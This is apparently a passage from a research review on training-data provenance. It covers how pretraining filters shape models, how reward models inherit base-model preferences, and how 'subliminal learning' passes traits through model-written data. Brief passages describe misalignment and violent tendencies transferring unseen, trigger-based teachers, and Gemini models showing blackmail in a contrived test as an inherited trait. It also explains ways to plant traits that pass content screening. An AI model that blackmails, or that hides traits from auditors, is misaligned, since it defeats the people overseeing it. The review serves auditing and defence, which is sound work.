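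But a published rule doesn't show what text it removed, which can be most of a corpus. DCLM-Baseline, another widely used open corpus, keeps 2.1% of the text in its original pool, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). Commercial developers disclose far less. In August 2025, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues) noted that several had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

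### How long a filter's effect lasts

O'Brien and colleagues tested how filtering changes a model, which the C4 audit did not. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. The stronger of their two filters dropped any document with at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of tokens, so differences between them are good evidence of the filter's effects.

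The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject, and no better than chance when they judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The keyword list was crude, though. In the last phase of training, a classifier reviewed the documents that the list had flagged and kept nearly half of them.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related papers over 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of those later safeguards. A team that fine-tunes an inherited model on unrelated data is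 therefore unlikely to accidentally fill the gap left by a forgotten filter.

Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of what the models originally trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a large amount in absolute terms. They also tested only small models without instruction tuning, and used only multiple-choice questions. The filtered models answered well when the researchers put a relevant abstract in the prompt. If a model has a search tool, someone who tests only the complete product could therefore miss the effect of a filter.

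Further training on the data a filter removed can close the gap between filtered and unfiltered models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. A filtered model with 3 billion parameters was worse than an unfiltered one at predicting laboratory results for viral proteins, with a rank correlation 0.116 lower. After further training on the withheld sequences, it had no measurable disadvantage. Although protein sequences differ from text, the result suggests that a developer who still has the rejected data can repair a filter's damage without retraining from scratch.

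Filtering seems to work less well against bad behaviour than against knowledge. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of web text. They then gave all the models the same kind of safety training, after which the models almost never complied with harmful requests. Next, they fine-tuned the models on school maths problems and tested them again.

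| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after maths training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten unsafe pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest pages made the model slightly worse. Adding text that explained why something was harmful or showed an assistant refusing helped. The full method, which also marked harmful passages with a special token during pretraining, reduced the rate to 8.4%. An auditor testing these models straight after safety training would have seen almost no difference between them, but their pretraining still affected how they behaved after a little harmless fine-tuning.

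Maini and colleagues suggest that a model has to see harmful text to learn how to respond to it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to general tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't require precise knowledge. Scientific facts, by contrast, come from few documents, so a filter can keep a model from learning them. This hypothesis is reasonable and fits Tice and colleagues' finding that the benefits of filtering text about AI shrink after post-training. But the studies differ in model size, data and tests, and none compares facts and tendencies directly.

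### Recovering a filter's effect

Dodge and colleagues could reconstruct what the word list had removed because C4's creators had published their scripts, although running them cost thousands of dollars. A developer can make this much easier by keeping the rejected text, or at least a random sample of it, along with each rule's decision on each document. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their rejected documents as a precaution, but a developer can study dangerous text without releasing it.

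The log should include what every rule would have decided, not just the rule that acted first. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), for example, tested filters on pages from Iocaine, a program that feeds machine-generated nonsense to AI companies' web crawlers. In DCLM-Baseline's pipeline, language detection removed 93.9% of the pages and a simple format rule removed the rest. The quality classifier never received any, but when the researchers ran it directly, it rated 89.7% of them good enough to keep. A log of removals alone would not show this failure. Retraining without the language detector might also show no effect, because the format rule could catch the same pages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a pipeline that scores documents before most of the filtering, which makes a complete log easier to produce.

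With such a log, an auditor can compare kept and removed text as Dodge and colleagues did. Suppose 0.11% of documents are in some dialect, and a rule removes 42% of these but 6.2% of the rest. A random sample of 100,000 documents contains about 110 in the dialect, enough to estimate their removal rate to within about 9 percentage points and clearly distinguish it from 6.2%. A sample of 10,000 contains only about 11, and the margin grows to about 29 points, so it is better to sample each rare kind of text separately.

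Auditors should also read some of the text, because a removal rate doesn't show whether the rule was right. For quality classifiers, they could follow *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), which examined the 25 highest- and lowest-ranked texts, and then the 20 that rose or fell most in rank between classifiers. The second comparison shows what each classifier favours, such as good grammar or particular symbols.

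Developers run ablations on small models to learn how a rule affects a model, which the evidence above does not show. *FineWeb2* used such comparisons to choose its filters, and the work on cross-lingual classifiers trained billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens. Most of these comparisons rely on general benchmarks, which can miss large differences in content. In *CuraWeb* (2026), a full filtering pipeline and a simpler, rules-only one gave similar benchmark results, although the full pipeline kept about twice as much text. Deas and colleagues point out that standard language benchmarks are unlikely to contain African American Language, so a filter could remove all of it without lowering the scores.

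The test therefore has to cover the kind of text the rule removes. For C4's word list, one could train two small models, one on data filtered with the list and one on the same data without that filter, and compare how well they answer questions about sexual health and predict transcripts of African American speech.

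## Reward models that keep the preferences of their base model

Like quality classifiers, reward models can favour some kinds of text for reasons that have little to do with merit. Some of these preferences come from the language model that developers build the reward model from. Developers normally know which model they used, but not how it affects the rewards.

### How a language model becomes a reward model

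A language model converts the text so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and its last layer uses this to predict the next token. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* describes the usual way to build a reward model, which is to put a new last layer on the hidden state that outputs a single score. Training on preference data then raises the score of the better response in each pair relative to the worse one. It usually assumes that the probability of a person preferring response y₁ to y₂ is

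P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( r(y₂) − r(y₁) ) )

Only the difference between the two scores matters, which helps explain how a leaning can survive. Suppose a reward model's score is r(y) = u·q(y) + v·a(y), where q measures how helpful a response is and a measures how much it stresses personal achievement. The difference within a pair is then

u·( q(y₁) − q(y₂) ) + v·( a(y₁) − a(y₂) )

If both responses stress achievement equally, the second part is zero and the pair provides no information about v. Many real pairs may be like this, as Bhatia and colleagues found with political and moral topics.

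### Scoring every possible one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called exhaustive token search. They asked ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The reward models were built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama's about 128,000, which is few enough to rank them all, including high-scoring tokens that nobody would have thought to try.

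One developer trained two of the reward models on the same preference data, starting one from Gemma and the other from Llama. The Gemma-based model scored versions of "love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest.

The scores in this example are noisy. The Llama-based model gave "Freedom" 3.27 and "Love" 2.67, so by the formula above it predicts that people would choose "Freedom" about 64% of the time. But it also gave "LOVE" 3.25 and "love" 2.28. Capitalization changed the score more than switching from "Love" to "Freedom" did, so a sound comparison needs many words and prompts.

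The study also found that common words tended to score higher than rare ones, even after it controlled for how positive the words were, although the strength of this effect varied by prompt. A reward model is supposed to judge an answer's merit, not how common its words are, so this may be a remnant of pretraining. The finding also suggests an untested explanation for how a new last layer, which starts with no preferences, could acquire those of the base model. The hidden state probably contains information about how expected a word is. If people tend to prefer natural-sounding answers, the new layer may learn to reward text to which the base model already gave high probability.

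### Agency and communion

In 2026, Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison with more words and prompts. They used two categories from psychology: agency, which concerns individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, which concerns relationships (love, family, friendship). Experts had already compiled and validated a dictionary of words for each. The researchers tested ten leading reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, with 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst, and the wording varied, with "of all time" replacing "ever" in some. The researchers compared the words' ranks rather than their scores because reward models score on very different scales.

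When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were real, with effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, but the two families overlapped a lot. If the ranks followed a normal distribution, a random result from the family that favoured a category would rank higher than a random result from the other family about 61% of the time.

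The highest-scoring words matter most, because reinforcement learning pushes a model towards them. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words in their top ten. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so they favoured agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based models.

The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing. This is a useful check, because a model that simply gave higher scores to familiar words would favour the same words either way. Three other categories showed no such reversal. For both kinds of question, Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher, so those differences are hard to interpret as values.

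Model family and size are also partly confounded in the sample, because three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. In the 2025 study, position on a reward-model leaderboard predicted how similarly two models ranked tokens far better than their starting model did. But the three highest-placed models were all Gemma-based, so the effects of leaderboard position and starting model are also hard to separate.

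To find where the difference began, the researchers looked at the language models themselves. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to agency and communion words. The split appeared both in the instruction-tuned versions, from which developers usually build reward models, and in the versions that had only been pretrained. The difference therefore existed before either company trained its model as an assistant, but these results don't identify which text caused it.

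### The implicit reward between two models

The researchers also wanted to compare the language models over the whole vocabulary, without choosing categories first. For this they used the implicit reward. Solving the ideal formula for the reward that turns model π₁ into model π₂ gives

r(y) = b · log( π₂(y) / π₁(y) ) + b · log Z

The last term is the same for every answer, so the log-probability ratio alone determines the ranking. The algebra works for any two models that give every answer a nonzero probability, so it applies to Llama and Gemma even though Llama was not trained from Gemma.

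In practice, the raw ratio is dominated by tokens that neither model would ever use. If a piece of computer code has a probability of 10⁻¹² in one model and 10⁻⁶ in the other, its log ratio is 13.8. If "Freedom" rises from 0.1 to 0.5, its log ratio is only 1.6, though this is the change a user would notice. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the token's average probability in the two models:

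score(y) = ½ ( π₁(y) + π₂(y) ) · log( π₂(y) / π₁(y) )

"Freedom" now scores 0.48 and the piece of code about 0.000007. The weighted score shows where the two models' answers visibly differ, though it is no longer a reward that would produce the second model exactly.

For the step from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" ranked first among 85,517 shared tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only the pair of asterisks that begins bold text. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes that the researchers compared, and the gap generally grew with model size.

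Some other results are harder to interpret. Llama favoured tokens including "Friend" and "Har". "Har" could be the start of "Harmony", a communion word, but a search over single tokens doesn't show how the answer would have continued.

To test the measure, the researchers planted a preference in a model and checked whether they could recover it. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 360 examples that answered questions about the best thing with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience", "tradition" and "duty". The fine-tuned model answered each of nine prompts that weren't in its training data with one of these words. The researchers compared it with the original model using eight candidate measures. Four of these, including the weighted score, ranked all ten words in the top ten when the conversation format matched the one used in training. With a different format, the weighted score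 and a closely related measure did best. The researchers chose the weighted score because swapping the two models reverses its ranking.

This test was fairly easy because training went through the examples 50 times, which creates a much stronger preference than most accidents would, and because the preference concerned exactly the kind of one-word answer being measured. It shows that the measure can detect a blatant change, but it doesn't establish the smallest change the measure can detect.

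### How much preference data it takes

The ten reward models differed in more than their starting point, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical settings and data for both. One pair of runs used about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, and the others used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. In an additional experiment, they started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. They also measured existing reward models from the GRM project, which had used far more data.

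| Starting models | Preference pairs | Difference in agency and communion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | narrowed early, then stayed |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | much reduced |
| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 | remained |
| Llama and Gemma (GRM) | over 630,000 | remained large |

In the Skywork runs, the gap was widest at the first snapshot, after 1,000 training steps. It then narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training.

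Christian and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma, and that the source of the data matters little. The threshold is uncertain. The models trained on the Skywork data twice, so they had seen about 51,000 different pairs a third of the way through training. The next 26,000 pairs were also new to them but hardly narrowed the gap. The study also reports only one run for each combination of model and data, although Itzhak and colleagues found that some biases change a good deal with the random seed.

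The Qwen-based model gives a clearer reason not to assume a general threshold. It favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based model, and training on the Skywork pairs did not reduce its difference from the others.

The GRM result may be partly due to the method. The project kept the language model's original last layer and added a term to preserve the model's ability to write text, which could also preserve its preferences. The best-known example, the "Freedom" and "Love" pair, came from the same project, so it may show more inheritance than ordinary reward models would.

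The number of pairs may be the wrong measure of how much relevant training a reward model gets. In the simple formula for the score, only pairs whose responses differ in how much they stress achievement can change v. A hundred thousand general-purpose pairs may contain few of these, and a much smaller set written to contrast agency with communion might work better. Baines and colleagues changed a language model's choices with 164 examples that addressed the right conflict, but nobody seems to have tried such a targeted set on inherited values in a reward model. A developer would first have to audit the preference data to learn what the existing pairs reward.

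### Longer answers

People rarely ask a chatbot for the greatest thing in one word. The 2025 study also ranked more than 7,000 things, people and concepts from a public voting site, many with names longer than one word. Five of the ten reward models put "Unconditional love" first, and at least three of them were Llama-based. The Llama-based models' preference for freedom over love evidently depends on which answers are available.

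The study also searched for high-scoring sequences of several tokens by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise the score. The results resembled the single-token ones, with "love" prominent again. But the main results of this search came from one Gemma-based model, so it's unclear from them whether the difference between model families extends to longer text.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on more ordinary questions. Two of the models were the same size and shared a training recipe, but one started from Llama and the other from Qwen. They gave each model questions that it could judge correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The Llama-based model sided with the user 31% of the time and the Qwen-based one 24%. The comparison is rough because each model had its own set of questions, but it suggests that the starting model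 can affect more than a choice between single words.

### From the reward to the trained model

Christian and colleagues say the differences among the top-scoring words matter for how language models trained on these rewards behave. That is plausible, but they did not train any language models to check.

The Llama-based reward model preferred "Freedom" to "Love" by about 0.59 points. Under the ideal formula with b = 0.25, this would multiply the odds of answering "Freedom" by about 11. But few training prompts involve such a choice, so the effect on ordinary answers could be much smaller.

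A language model may also get the same leaning twice, from its own pretraining and from the reward, and current advice makes this more likely. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained one language model, Tulu 3 8B, with 17 different reward models. Reasonably good reward models from the same lineage raised its average benchmark score from 54 to around 60. The results were significantly worse when the reward model came from Llama 3.1 Instruct, even though Tulu and Llama Instruct share the same pretrained model. *RewardBench 2* therefore recommends matching the lineages. This makes sense for performance, but a reward model that shares the trained model's leanings is less able to correct them.

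Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report the closest independent parallel in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They trained Qwen and Llama models on two preference datasets with two algorithms, making eight combinations. They asked each model what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's disappointing cake, and used the answers to estimate how much weight the model gave to being informative, being kind and making a certain impression. Qwen put more weight on information than Llama for every pairing of dataset and algorithm. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training, and the two models never converged, much like the reward models in the Skywork runs. One dataset moved both models towards information, but the difference between them remained.

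However, Murthy and colleagues used the same reward model wherever their algorithm needed one. Their result therefore shows that a language model's own starting point persists, but not that a reward model passes on its leanings. To separate these effects, researchers could train a Llama and a Gemma language model, each once with a Llama-based reward model and once with a Gemma-based one, and compare their ordinary answers. With models of 2 or 3 billion parameters, these four runs would take fairly little compute.

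### Removing a bias from the reward model

Besides collecting more preference data, another possible remedy is to edit biases out of finished reward models, which Fein and colleagues tried. They averaged the hidden states for answers with some feature, such as extra length, and separately for answers without it. They then removed the part of every hidden state that lay along the direction between the two averages. In an older reward model that favoured long answers, this cut the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. Across the five models, accuracy on a general benchmark fell by less than one percentage point.

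The method did not work well on the tendency to side with the user, because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. Fein and colleagues did not try it on agency and communion, which could be just as hard to separate from what makes an answer good. Advice about a family quarrel, for instance, should probably mention relationships more often than achievement.

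## Subliminal learning: traits passed on through model-written data

A preference or habit that a language model learns from a reward can spread to models that never train on that reward, because developers often train new models on the outputs of earlier ones. In this process, called distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Distillation gives a small, cheap model much of a larger one's ability, and the teacher can write examples far faster than people can.

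A search for "goblin" in the reused rollouts could reveal the habit in OpenAI's models. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can also pass through data that contains no visible sign of it.

### The experiments

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main experiment on open models. It has five steps:

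1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. A fresh copy of the same model, the student, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the prompt about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

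The student often names the teacher's favorite animal. When Nief and colleagues used wolves, the share of a Qwen model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in the best run with the model's default system prompt. Preferences for some animals, including dolphins, never transferred, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

Training on long lists of numbers could by itself change a model's answers about animals, so researchers usually train a second student, as a control, on numbers that the same model wrote without the trait. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), long training on numbers damaged the language ability of both kinds of student, but the controls did not acquire the preference. This is strong evidence that the teacher's trait causes the preference.

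Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. It also occurred when the teacher had acquired its preference through fine-tuning, which is how a forgotten reward would instill one. The data could be code or written reasoning instead of numbers, and misaligned teachers could pass on their misalignment too. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reported that models picked up violent tendencies from training data that didn't mention violence.

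### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains the proof's central step, which takes only a little algebra.

Suppose that training for a trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. This also changes its outputs on an unrelated task, such as writing numbers, by about J·d. Here J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The student still has the original weights, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by the same J·d. One step of training to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by

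s = a · Jᵀ J d

where a is the learning rate. The inner product of the two movements shows whether they point in a similar direction:

d · s = a · |J d|²

A square is never negative, so the student's first step cannot move it against the teacher's direction. If the trait changed the teacher's outputs on the unrelated task at all, the step moves the student some way towards the teacher. If d was a step of training for the trait, moving in that direction also strengthens the trait in the student.

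For example, suppose a model has only two weights, w₁ and w₂, its liking for owls is 2w₁ + w₂, and its score for writing the number 87 is w₁ + 2w₂. Training it to like owls moves the weights by (0.2, 0.1), which also raises the score for 87 by 0.4. A student that trains only to match this score, with step size a = 0.1, moves its weights by 0.1 × 0.4 × (1, 2), or (0.04, 0.08). Its liking for owls rises by 0.16, even though it trained only on numbers.

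Suppose a student comes from a different model, in which the score for 87 is the same but the liking for owls is 2w₁ − 3w₂. The same step lowers this student's liking for owls by 0.16. The link between owls and 87 arose by chance in one model's weights, and the theorem doesn't cover models without that link. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) supports this explanation. Adding random noise to a model's weights, then using the noisy model as both teacher and student, made the effect stronger.

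The theorem covers only one small training step, while real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the same mechanism works over a whole training run. They used a small image classifier with one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started with the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to imitate only the three extra outputs, on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of handwritten digits, compared with about 10% for guessing.

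The student's steps were almost perpendicular to the direction that would improve digit recognition, but 78% of them had a small component towards it. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from every step, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student still imitated the three outputs as well as before. The small push in the theorem therefore seems to explain the result, at least in this classifier. To use this removal as a remedy, a developer would have to know the trait already.

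### What the student learns

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give a more specific explanation for language models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that a system prompt about loving cats has much the same effect as adding a steering vector to the model's internal activations, as researchers did with the persona vectors in Olmo 3. Training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar vector. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student learned almost none of the preference from them.

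This account also predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals. The better an animal's vector worked when added directly, the more often students acquired the preference. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector didn't work and students didn't acquire the preference.

It is less clear which features of the numbers matter. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones, preserving only how often each number came first in an answer. The random numbers still produced 40–92% of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. In earlier experiments with larger models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, which suggested that their order mattered. The signal probably takes different forms in different models, which makes it hard to write a general filter against it.

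### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues failed to pass traits between models with different starting weights, as one would expect from the theorem. This result also fits Blank and colleagues' account, because different models represent the same concept with different vectors. When Blank and colleagues added OLMo's own vector for a trait to OLMo, it became worse at predicting the numbers written by a Qwen model with that trait.

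But the theorem shows only that a shared starting point is enough, not that it is necessary. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small students on numbers and varied what the students shared with their teachers. The table gives the proportion of students that were more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal, and the typical gain in probability among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
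|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row is well above chance, so transfer between unrelated models is possible, though usually weak. The largest gains between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's language ability, which a developer would probably notice. Controls are especially important here because, as *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) points out, numbers from a teacher without any added trait can already shift the answers of a student from another model.

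The results were quite different for on-policy distillation, an increasingly common method in which the student writes the text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. With this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In a comparison of small Pythia models, students with the same starting point as their teacher had no consistent advantage.

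Much of this transfer has a simpler cause in the teacher's probabilities, which included one for the word "bear" at every position even though the text never mentioned bears. In a version of the method that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, leaving out animal names sharply reduced the effect. The signal was therefore fairly plain in the probabilities but absent from the text, so an auditor who kept only the text would miss it.

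### Fragile, but hard to rule out

Nief and colleagues stress that the effect is fragile. Their students usually showed the preference only under the system prompt they had trained with. In the run where wolves reached 50.4% of answers under Qwen's default system prompt, they appeared in only 12.9% without one. The effect also depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, so they called it an artifact of LoRA.

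That conclusion now looks too strong, because Tang and colleagues obtained the effect in a small Pythia model while training all its weights. The dependence on the prompt isn't very reassuring either, because a developer's default system prompt may well appear in both training and use, and an auditor who tests the model without it could miss the trait.

Narrow habits seem to pass from teacher to student less easily than broad ones. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers that refused requests whenever a certain trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this habit, while students trained on the teachers' output probabilities could inherit much more. A trait may also change when it passes to a student. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students of teachers with a favourite colour sometimes moved more towards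 a related colour than towards the teacher's own. In Nief and colleagues' work, students of teachers that preferred wolves often chose the wolverine. A test for the teacher's exact trait can therefore be negative even when the student has inherited a related one.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) studied 14 quirks that researchers had planted in teacher models. These quirks are closer than favourite animals to the habits that worry developers. Removing every training example flagged as showing a quirk did not significantly change how often the students admitted to having it. One teacher became peppier as a conversation went on, and its student acquired this quirk even though it was trained on single exchanges, which cannot show a change over a conversation.

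Subliminal learning may also help explain why Google DeepMind had so little success filtering Gemini's fine-tuning data. The company describes negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test as hereditary traits, which models trained on the answers of earlier Gemini models tend to share. Replacing the answers fixed the confusion about dates, but the new answers differed in both content and writer, so that experiment does not show which of the two mattered.

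### What to record about training data

These results mean that searching for visible signs of a trait can show that a dataset is contaminated, but not that it is clean. If a goblin-loving model wrote the data, a keyword search that finds no goblins is weak evidence that the data is clean. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) also found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that harmful training data can pass content screening.

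Developers therefore need to record which version of a model wrote each batch of data, because two versions in the same family can differ in the reward that matters. The record should also include the system prompt, which was the only source of the trait in many of these experiments. If the student learned from another model's probabilities, the record should name that model, even though the student wrote the text.

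Models that only select data belong in the record too. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) studied subsets of an existing preference dataset that a model had chosen by how well each pair agreed with a prompt describing a trait. Training on such a subset could make student models more sycophantic, including students built on other models, even though the model that chose the subset had written none of the text.

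Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher at all. They generated random numbers with an ordinary program, estimated how training on each one would affect a model's favourite animal, and excluded some of them. Training on the rest changed the model's stated favourite. The result is preliminary, and the numbers that worked differed even between versions of one model trained with different random seeds. Still, the filter had an effect that nobody could guess from the remaining data.

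### Recovering the trait from the data or the weights

When the record is missing, an investigator can sometimes recover the trait using the model itself. Hu and colleagues showed that, in theory, the system prompt that produced a dataset makes it more probable than any other prompt does. Their method, SALVE, searches for that prompt. It first finds a set of vectors that, used in place of a system prompt, make the data as probable as possible. It then prompts the model to put the vectors into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data.

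SALVE produced a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number data from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. It could also recover traits from datasets that had no visible effect on the student. Those traits might matter later if another team reuses the data with different training settings. The investigator needs the dataset and a model's weights, and in the number experiments that model had also written the data. Hu and colleagues designed the method for traits that come from a prompt, and traits from an old reward may be harder to put into words.

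Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, start from the changes in the student's weights instead. If one teacher writes several datasets that teach different skills, they will all carry the same trait, so the researchers look for a direction shared by the weight changes. An investigator can then amplify that direction to see what the trait is, or remove it. This worked on animal preferences without specifying the animal in advance, and removal hardly affected the student's performance. But the method requires a shared base model and knowledge of which datasets came from the same teacher.

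### Detecting rewritten prompts

Other methods are meant to reconstruct parts of the missing record. Developers often have a model rewrite the prompts in a training set to make them clearer. In *Refinement Provenance Inference*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to tell from the trained model which prompts had been rewritten.

Their auditor fine-tunes a copy of the same base model on a known mixture of original and rewritten prompts. For each example, the auditor measures the probability the copy assigns to the correct answer, how highly it ranks the answer's tokens, and how much fine-tuning changed these figures. The auditor then trains a classifier to distinguish original from rewritten prompts from these measurements, and applies it to the model under investigation.

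The classifier does only slightly better than chance. Given a random rewritten example and a random original one, it scores the rewritten one higher 62–71% of the time, depending on the models and the task. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of original prompts, it catches only 13–22% of rewritten ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts are rewritten and the classifier catches 20% of them at that threshold. It would flag 20 rewritten prompts and 9 original ones, so nearly a third of its flags would be wrong.

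It may be more useful for estimating how much of a dataset a model rewrote. With the same error rates, and if a share ρ of the prompts is rewritten, the classifier flags a share

f = 0.20ρ + 0.01(1 − ρ)

If it flags 105 of 1,000 prompts, ρ is about 50%, plus or minus about 10 percentage points. This assumes the error rates from the auditor's own copy hold for the other model.

The method needs token probabilities, the base model, and training examples with their correct answers, which an outsider rarely has. It also worked about as well when different models had rewritten the prompts for the auditor's copy and for the model under investigation. This helps an auditor who doesn't know which model did the rewriting, but it means the classifier responds to something the rewriting models have in common and can't be used to identify either one. The study covered only rewritten prompts with unchanged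 answers, whereas in the number experiments the trait passed through the answers.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

Auditors can test whether one model descends from another because fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's outputs on a set of prompts with those of its suspected parent and of unrelated control models. If the suspected parent matches the model on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control matches it on 540, the difference of 8 percentage points is about 3.6 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The auditor only needs to query the models, but poorly chosen controls could make an ordinary similarity look like descent.

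*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that this test does not show which model came first, though other methods recover the order from the weights. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) instead looks for all of a model's ancestors in a list of candidates. Its benchmark contains 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters and family lines up to three steps deep, which is small compared with the pipelines of large developers.

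An auditor with access to two models' weights can test whether the models were trained independently. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents tests that work even for models with different architectures and can detect that a smaller model was cut out of a larger one.

All these tests check whether one model was built from another, not whether it learned from another's text. If a developer trains a Llama model on answers from a Qwen model, the student has none of the teacher's weights, and a test of the weights could correctly find no common origin. The tests can still help trace hidden traits, because they can show whether a suspected teacher and its student share a base model. If the two models do, investigators have good reason to check the student for the teacher's known traits, using the system prompt from the student's training. If they don't, hidden transfer through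 text is less likely, but on-policy distillation could still have passed a trait on.

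## The Dolci audit: reading what preference data rewards before training on it

Developers can check preference data for unwanted traits before training a model on it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) did this with Dolci, the open training data behind the Olmo 3 models. The research institute Ai2 built Dolci's 259,922 preference pairs largely with heuristics and a judging model. Bhalla and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, predicted which habits the pairs would strengthen, trained models to check, and tried to prevent the unwanted ones. Their predictions held up well overall, but they could prevent only some of the unwanted habits.

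### One score for many qualities

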